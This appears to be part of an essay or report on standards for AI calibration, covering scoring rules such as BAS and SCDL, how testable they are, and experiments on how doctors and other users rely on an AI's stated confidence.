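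These are the same penalties as in a decision curve, with giving an answer in place of treating a patient. BAS is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which makes it the area under the decision curve. For an answer with confidence *s*, the average works out as

*s* if the answer is right, and *s* + ln(1 − *s*) if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. The physician from the first section was right on 70% of the diagnoses she was 90% sure of and 60% of those she was 60% sure of, so she would score 0.22 on average. If she had said 70% instead of 90%, she would score 0.29. Wu and colleagues prove that a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right.

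They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3, all since overtaken by newer models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE, 0.681 and 0.688. But Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with nearly 100% confidence. ECE barely distinguishes an error made at 99% confidence from one made at 90%, although the first misleads many cautious users whom the second would not.

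All 12 models had a negative BAS on SimpleQA, so on average their users would have done better to ignore them completely. On medical exam questions, all 12 had positive scores.

Recalibration raised Llama's SimpleQA score from −2.97 to 0.02. But Llama was right on only 19.4% of the questions, and it would also have scored 0.02 by stating 19.4% confidence on every one. Recalibration therefore prevented the harm without making the model's confidence noticeably more informative.

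Having Llama list three possible answers with a probability for each also helped, raising its score to −0.25 without any recalibration.

BAS gives all thresholds equal weight, which may not suit a particular use. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that every proper scoring rule for yes-or-no events averages the losses from decisions at different thresholds. The Brier score also weights thresholds equally, but it holds *B* + *C* fixed, so the loss from a mistake can't exceed 1. BAS holds *B* fixed and lets *C* grow without limit. Choosing a score therefore also means choosing which decisions matter most. Wu and colleagues let users set their own weights. A hospital whose thresholds all lie between 10% and 30% should give no weight to thresholds outside that range.

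### Disputed or unknown costs

A decision-relative standard needs values for *B* and *C*, and people may disagree about them. A patient who has had a bad reaction to a drug may consider unnecessary treatment far worse than her doctor does. The benefit may also be uncertain because nobody knows how well the drug works. If the drug in the first example is half as effective as the hospital thought, *B* is 2 instead of 4, and the threshold rises from 20% to 33%. The AI's error then no longer affects anyone's treatment, and the AI goes from doing much worse than the doctor (150 against 350) to much better (170 against 90).

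One reply is that the hospital only needs a range of reasonable thresholds. The uncorrected AI does worse than the doctor at every threshold from 12% to 25% and better at every threshold from 35% to 60%, so disagreement within either range doesn't affect the choice. It matters only if the range includes a point where the two decision curves cross, such as 30%. The hospital should settle the range before anyone tests the AI, or the developer could pick whichever thresholds favor its product.

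Another reply is to recalibrate the AI, so that nobody has to agree first on how bad each kind of error is. Hullman and colleagues point out that calibrated probabilities let people who weigh errors differently each make their own trade-off. This is a good reply, but it also gives some support to a fixed standard, because the less a hospital knows about its patients' thresholds, the more reason it has to want good calibration at every probability.

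### One chatbot and countless decisions

A company that sells a sepsis alarm knows roughly what hospitals will do with it, but a company that runs a general chatbot doesn't know what users will do with its answers. One person may ask about a cough to decide whether to see a doctor, another to decide whether to visit her grandmother, and each has a different threshold for acting.

Even one hospital may use the same figures for several decisions. Suppose its pharmacist orders drugs for the number of sick patients implied by the stated risks. The doctor's figures imply 90 + 120 + 70 = 280 and the AI's imply 235, but only 155 patients are sick. The doctor's errors did no harm when the hospital used the 20% threshold to decide whom to treat, but they would lead the pharmacist to order nearly twice as much as needed. A hospital that approves figures for one decision therefore has to check them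 again before using them for another.

Limiting a general chatbot's calibration decision loss would protect its users across all their decisions at once. This is still a fixed standard, because the developer has to keep one measure of error below one limit for every use. It is better than a limit on ECE because it counts only errors that could change a decision. But like a limit on ECE, it allows users to lose the same fraction of what is at stake in every decision, however serious.

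As a compromise, developers could set limits for the kinds of decisions they can foresee. A chatbot company can predict that many users will be deciding whether to seek medical help, even though it can't list every question they will ask. Missing a serious illness is usually much worse than an unnecessary appointment, so even a low probability of serious illness can justify seeing a doctor. The company could therefore test whether symptoms turn out to be serious about 2% of the time when its chatbot gives them a 2% chance of being serious. The difference between 70% and 80% matters much less for this decision, because someone with either risk should see a doctor.

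### Protection and testing

A standard is of little use if nobody can check whether an AI meets it. Rossellini and colleagues want a measure of calibration to have two properties, which are hard to combine. It should be actionable, meaning that a low error guarantees good decisions, and testable, meaning that it can be estimated from a limited number of cases.

Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, show why a measure that ignores tiny changes in probability can't protect everyone who acts on the forecasts. Their example reverses the earlier one of forecasts just above and below 50%. It never rains on the half of days with a 50.01% forecast and always rains on the half with 49.99%. The smooth calibration error is close to zero, but someone who takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day. Adding a little random noise to the forecasts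 would make her right about half the time, as often as she would be with a constant 50% forecast.

ECE and calibration decision loss detect this problem, but nobody can reliably estimate them for an AI that can state any probability. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if a method uses *n* cases to guarantee a low ECE, whatever the data, its forecasts must nearly always take one of at most *n*² values. Platt scaling cannot offer this guarantee because its corrected probabilities can take any value in a continuous range.

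They propose a compromise called cutoff calibration error. For any range of stated probabilities, such as 20% to 45%, the tester finds the difference between the number of events the forecasts imply and the number that happened, then divides it by the total number of cases. The error is the largest result for any range. For the imaginary AI it is 0.08, because its 30% forecasts for 400 patients imply that 120 were sick, and 40 were.

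Nobody loses more than twice the cutoff error compared with the best rule that acts only above some cutoff. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of rules, such as taking an umbrella only when the forecast is between 20% and 50%. Rossellini and colleagues think this limit is reasonable because no one would follow such a rule. But a higher forecast doesn't always mean that rain is more likely. It rained more often when the Weather Channel gave a 70% chance of rain than when it gave 80%. Someone whose threshold for acting lay between the two actual rates would have done best to act on the 70% forecasts and not the 80% ones.

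Their proof also guarantees less in practice than it might seem to, because it requires about 5 million cases to ensure with 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.01 of the true cutoff error. With fewer cases, the estimate is probably much more accurate than the proof guarantees, since proofs of this kind have to cover the worst possible data.

Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, prove that some compromise is unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might give probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every stated probability in a sample would then be different, so someone looking back could match each one to its outcome and find a rule that would have been right every time, such as "treat 0.4127 as certain and 0.4131 as impossible". This rule would have gained a user with a squared-error payoff at least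 (1/3)² = 1/9 per case. A measure that counts every possible loss must therefore be at least 1/9 on the sample, however large the sample is, even though the forecaster's true calibration error is zero.

Their solution is for users to round each probability to a coarser scale, such as multiples of 1/16, and act on the rounded number. Many cases then share each number, which gives enough evidence to estimate the actual rate for each. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), sets the scale by balancing the error from rounding against the calibration error that remains. Anyone who rounds in the recommended way loses at most four times the SCDL, whatever decision they face.

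The table compares this measure with earlier ones. The last column is approximate and follows from how fast each measure's estimation error shrinks as the number of cases grows.

| Measure | Whom a low error protects | Extra cases needed to cut the estimation error to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | Everyone who acts on the exact number | No number is enough |
| Cutoff calibration error | Everyone, but only compared with rules that use a cutoff | 100 times as many |
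| Square root of smooth calibration error | Everyone who adjusts how they respond to the number | 10,000 times as many |
| ECE with rounded probabilities | Everyone who rounds in the same way | 1,000 times as many |
| SCDL | Everyone who rounds in the recommended way | Somewhat more than 100 times as many |

In most settings of Bairaktari and colleagues' experiments, SCDL also varied less from sample to sample than the other measures. Unlike cutoff calibration error, it still tracked users' losses when the forecasts were out of order.

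*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (September 2026) introduces another measure, rankECE, and argues that it is testable and actionable. If Bairaktari and colleagues' proof applies to rankECE, the measure can't protect everyone who acts on the exact number, so anyone adopting it should check which users or rules its guarantee leaves out.

Having an AI state probabilities only in fixed steps makes ECE easier to measure. It also helps testers calculate the loss for any decision, which they can do once they have estimated how often the events given each probability actually happen.

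The difficulty also mostly disappears when a hospital has one known decision to make. It can then directly measure the gain from acting on the AI's figures, without estimating calibration at every probability. In the example with a 20% threshold, acting on the AI's figures gained 150 per thousand patients, and acting on the doctor's gained 350. If the hospital tried each on a separate thousand patients, chance would typically shift the difference by about 67, so a true gap of 200 would usually be clear.

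## What people do with an AI's stated confidence

A hospital still has to find out whether its doctors act on an AI's stated confidence, even if doing so would help patients. All three standards assume that someone who hears 80% believes 80%. In experiments, people have followed confident AI advice that was wrong, ignored good advice, and become more confident than either they or the AI had reason to be.

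### Showing the probability

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested whether students catch more of an AI's mistakes when they can see its probabilities. A hundred students each did ten puzzles, choosing the shape that completed a pattern. Twenty worked without the AI. Four other groups of 20 saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a heatmap, a written explanation, or the AI's probability for every option. The researchers chose puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

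Students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes (30 out of 80), compared with 16.2% (13 out of 80) for students who read a fluent explanation. But the differences among the four groups with AI help narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .055). The explanations also came from the chatbot Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialized image model, so one AI's mistakes may have been easier to spot.

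A second experiment gave 80 students questions from the American law school entrance exam, along with ChatGPT-5 answers that were again right six times in ten. Explanations did better this time, and the differences were clearly significant.

| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | AI's mistakes corrected | AI's right answers accepted | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape puzzles | Explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% | 57.0% |
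| Shape puzzles | Probabilities | 37.5% | 75.8% | 60.5% |
| Law exam | Explanation | 47.5% | 89.2% | 72.5% |
| Law exam | Probabilities | 35.0% | 55.0% | 47.0% |
| Law exam | Nothing else | 27.5% | 62.5% | 48.5% |

On the law questions, the students who saw probabilities would have scored higher, at 60%, if they had copied the AI every time. One likely reason is that ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, so the probabilities were a poor guide to when it was wrong, whereas the image model spread its probabilities more widely. A written argument may also be easier to check when the question is itself an argument. The two experiments differed in task, model and explanations, so they can't separate these possibilities.

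Explanations can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In a third experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer shape puzzles alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, then after seeing an explanation or a heatmap. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing the explanation or heatmap made them more confident, but their accuracy was then 48.8%.

Other experiments found modest benefits from displaying uncertainty. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), people were slightly more accurate when they saw the AI's uncertainty as well as its prediction, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049). Their confidence also tracked their accuracy most closely in that condition. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that seeing the AI's confidence made people follow it more when it was right and less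 when it was wrong.

### The AI's past record

A hospital could instead tell doctors how often the AI has been right. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to guess whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone. The others saw an AI's prediction, either by itself or with one of three additions: a statement that the AI was right 80% of the time overall, its confidence in that prediction, or its accuracy for similar people. After ten practice guesses, each participant made 40 guesses and learned the right answer after each one.

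The two published accounts of this experiment disagree. Behzad and colleagues say that any information about the AI's performance improved people's decisions compared with having none. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), a later article for doctors, says that stating the overall accuracy "did not improve decisions at all", while accuracy on similar cases did help. Both could be true if the comparison group in the first account had no AI and the one in the second saw only the AI's predictions. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence that overall accuracy figures are useless.

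The finding about similar cases is more consistent. In both accounts, seeing how often the AI was right on similar cases helped people judge when to trust it, although the earlier account describes the advantage over ordinary confidence as slight. This record is close to a recalibrated probability, because it replaces the AI's own confidence with the share of similar cases it got right. The record can still mislead people, and the researchers chose the cases so that for half of the AI's mistakes, both its confidence and its record on similar people were too reassuring.

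Telling people an AI's overall accuracy may help mainly when it corrects a wrong expectation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, people expected AIs of low and medium quality to be more accurate than they were, and relied on them less after learning the real figures. Their expectations of the best AI were already about right, so learning its accuracy made no difference. But understanding the figure isn't always enough. Gaole He, Stefan Buijsman and colleagues used analogies to explain an AI's accuracy to people predicting whether borrowers would repay loans, but the analogies did not lead participants to rely on the AI appropriately. The researchers suspect that participants relied on it too little because they overrated their own ability.

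Asking doctors to consider whether an AI is right may do little to improve their diagnoses. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 Japanese physicians 20 written cases, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The list included the correct diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they thought the list included it. They diagnosed 41.5% of the cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other ten, a difference that could easily be chance.

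The question didn't help because the physicians usually failed to recognize bad lists. They said yes about three-quarters of the time, so they recognized 87 of 100 good lists but only 36 of 100 bad ones. The system displayed no confidence, so they had to judge each list from its contents and the case alone. With ten physicians in each group, the trial could have detected only a large effect.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

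*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether calibration matters to users by varying it. In the experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI with high, medium or low confidence, and then revised their answers. The AI was right half the time. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence was "calibrated" and by 2 points when it was "miscalibrated".

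Fregosi and colleagues counted the AI as calibrated when it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. This standard is too strict, because a perfectly calibrated AI that says 80% will still be wrong one time in five. It also mixes calibration with resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The study therefore shows that people do better when the AI's confidence has good resolution, but it doesn't measure the effect of a 10-point or 20-point calibration error.

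People can learn to correct an AI's stated confidence if they get feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people 50 trials each. On every trial they saw an AI's answer and confidence, judged whether the answer was right, and immediately found out. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its pattern of confidence varied between groups.

| The AI's confidence | Correct judgments, first ten trials | Correct judgments, last ten trials |
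|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

The task was unusually easy to learn, so miscalibration may matter more in settings where people learn more slowly. The distributions that Li and Steyvers used imply that the overconfident AI was almost always wrong when it said 60% and almost always right when it said 90%. People only had to learn the cut-off, which is much easier than learning that an AI is right 65% of the time when it says 80%. They also got instant feedback, whereas doctors rarely find out at once whether a diagnosis was right. Even so, 44% of the people who saw reversed confidence failed to learn the pattern.

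Exaggerated confidence might even help users who don't react enough to advice. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) found that showing an AI as more confident than it really was could improve people's final answers, even when the original AI was well calibrated. In tasks such as identifying the period of a painting, people placed a slider between two possible answers before seeing the AI's advice (Stanford HAI, *Worse AI counterintuitively enhances human decision making and performance*).

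Suppose a doctor thinks a patient is as likely to be ill as not, and the AI correctly puts the probability of illness at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If she gives the AI's advice only half the weight it deserves (measured in log odds), she will end up at 2 to 1, or 67%. To bring her to 80%, the AI would have to display 94%, or 16 to 1. But a colleague who accepts the displayed figure would believe 94%. The first doctor may also learn to give the AI more weight, and the exaggeration would start to mislead her too.

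### Words in place of numbers

Fregosi and colleagues expressed the AI's confidence in words because people interpret numbers differently. They cite one study that treated 75% as high confidence and another that treated it as medium. But people also interpret words differently. Suppose a chatbot calls an answer "likely" whenever its probability is between 60% and 80%, and 70% of these answers are right. The chatbot is overconfident for a user who takes "likely" to mean 85% and underconfident for one who takes it to mean 55%.

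Testing such a chatbot therefore requires asking users how likely they think its answers are to be right, then comparing their estimates with how often the answers are right. Researchers at UC Irvine (2025) call the mismatch between what language models know and what users believe about their answers the "calibration gap". Their "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well people and models separate right answers from wrong ones. A company could narrow the calibration gap by printing a number beside the word, though people may still interpret the number differently. Behzad and colleagues cite research suggesting that displays of uncertainty without probabilities can help people decide when to trust a system, so the words may be worth keeping.

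### Advice without any stated confidence

Many AI answers come with no stated confidence, and people may then treat the answer itself as a reason to be confident. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong.

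In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% when they could ask it for advice. The third experiment, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Some participants won 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| | Declined to answer | Right | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 30 |
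| AI, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 76 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 38 |
| AI, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 74 |

If the confidence figures are percentages, people without AI were about as confident as they were accurate, while people with AI were overconfident by more than 55 percentage points. Financial incentives led people to ask the AI slightly less often and improved their accuracy, but barely affected their confidence when the AI was available. The effect on declining was just as strong in a later experiment where the advice appeared automatically.

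These experiments show that people failed to notice when they had no good reason to believe the answer. They don't show that AI usually makes people less accurate, because the questions were unusual and stronger models often correctly answered most of the questions the researchers checked. Nobody saw a probability, and a low one might have led more people to decline.

AI advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes a 440-person experiment in which people became less confident after a recommendation that disagreed with their own judgment, especially if they rejected it. This is compatible with the result from the film questions, because most people had no firm answer to those questions for the AI to contradict.

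### The AI, the user and the pair

An AI can be well calibrated while the person using it is not, and we can't infer from either one's calibration whether the probabilities they reach together are calibrated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows how much the AI's calibration and the user's can differ. In its experiment, 300 novices looked at images of white blood cells and judged the probability that the cells were cancerous. They practised alone, then with an AI that was right 94% of the time, and finally took a test without it. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only its yes-or-no answers.

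Only the group that saw the cautious, miscalibrated probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between its stated probabilities and the actual rates fell from about 25 points to 20. Accuracy improved by similar amounts in all three groups, from around 70%. A calibrated AI that is right 94% of the time has to sound nearly certain in most cases, which is a bad example for someone who is right 70% of the time. The experiment tested people after they stopped seeing the AI's probabilities, so it doesn't show that the cautious ones would also have led to the best decisions while people could still see them.

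How well calibrated a user and an AI are together depends on whether they rely on the same evidence. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. X-rays show a shadow in 400 of the sick patients and 100 of the healthy ones, so 80% of patients with a shadow are sick, as are 20% of those without one. An AI that reads only the X-rays and gives these percentages as the patients' risks is perfectly calibrated, and so is a doctor who does the same.

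Now she sees a shadow, puts the chance of disease at 80%, and learns that the AI's estimate is the same. If she treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she multiplies odds of 4 to 1 by another 4 and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But the AI's estimate adds no information beyond what she already got from the X-ray, and 80% of these patients are still sick. When there is no shadow, the same mistake takes her from 20% to 6%. Her combined estimate is 14 points off for every patient, although she and the AI were each perfectly calibrated.

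If she had instead listened to the patient's chest and found an equally informative sign that was independent of the X-ray, 94% would have been right. Of the 1,000 patients, 320 sick ones and 20 healthy ones would have both signs. So an AI's 80% should move one doctor to 94% and leave another where she was, and no change to the AI's number alone can suit both. (Half the patients are sick here to keep the arithmetic simple. With a rare disease, the doctor would also have to avoid counting the base rate twice.)

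When users have information of their own, Hullman and colleagues suggest a better target, a probability that is correct given both the human's prediction and the AI's. A hospital could work towards this by recording the doctor's probability before she sees the AI's, then finding out what share of patients are sick for each combination of the two. In the example, the hospital would learn whether patients given 80% by both have an 80% or a 94% chance of being sick. This again takes a lot of data, since ten levels of confidence for each make 100 combinations. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study mathematically what happens when a calibrated human and a calibrated AI work together.

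Users can also give the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky's *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found this in an online fact-checking experiment and attributed much of it to people's overconfidence in their own information. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident. This saves time when the AI is right, but it makes people least likely to gather their own evidence when the AI is confidently wrong.

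### Testing the AI or testing the pair

The doctor's final decision affects the patient, which is a strong reason to apply a standard to the decisions doctors make with an AI's help. An AI that passes every calibration test can still do harm if doctors count its evidence twice or ignore its warnings. The bail judges who could override an algorithm, for example, mostly did worse than the algorithm would have done alone.

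The same three standards could apply to a person and an AI working together. A hospital could compare doctors who use the AI with doctors who don't, set a limit on the calibration error of the AI-assisted doctors' final probabilities, or measure how much patients gain from those doctors' final decisions. In each case, it would need to choose at random which doctors or cases get AI help, record final probabilities as well as decisions, and use the display that doctors will see in practice.

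The test also has to measure accepting good advice separately from rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a score for appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% as people received more detailed advice and explanations. People were agreeing with the AI more often, but they hadn't become better at detecting its mistakes. Agreeing more often raised the score because the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always agreed would have scored 75%.

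Joint tests need more cases as AI improves. To measure the share of mistakes that users catch, to within 10 percentage points, a tester needs up to about 96 mistakes, assuming they are independent. Users have to review 240 cases to see 96 mistakes if the AI is wrong 40% of the time, and 1,600 if it is wrong 6% of the time. Testers can add mistakes, as Cohen and colleagues effectively did by choosing the puzzles, but this may make users more suspicious than they would be in practice.

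Testing the AI alone is much cheaper than testing it together with its users. A developer can run it on thousands of old cases with known outcomes and repeat the test for every new version. A joint result applies only to the kind of users, training and display that were tested, and a new model may change how users respond. A company that sells a general chatbot could test a sample of its users on common questions, but it can't test everyone who might rely on the answers.

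A joint standard by itself could also reward a developer for exaggerating. If doctors underreact to advice, an AI that displays 94% when its actual estimate is 80% might produce better decisions than one that displays 80%, at least until doctors adjust or someone else uses the number. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, question whether ordinary calibration is the right target for an AI that advises people. Their challenge is a good reason to test with users, but it doesn't strongly justify giving up calibrated numbers, which anyone can check and reuse.

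It makes sense to require both tests where the stakes justify them, and to divide the responsibility. The developer controls the AI's probabilities and should have to show that they are calibrated. The hospital controls who uses them, with what training and alongside what other evidence, so it should check the final decisions. If the AI passes but doctors using it fail, the hospital can change the display or the training, or have doctors record their own estimate first. A simple rule would also have raised accuracy in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule was to accept the AI's answer when its highest probability was well ahead of the next, and otherwise keep the student's answer. The researchers calculated this afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs testing on new answers.
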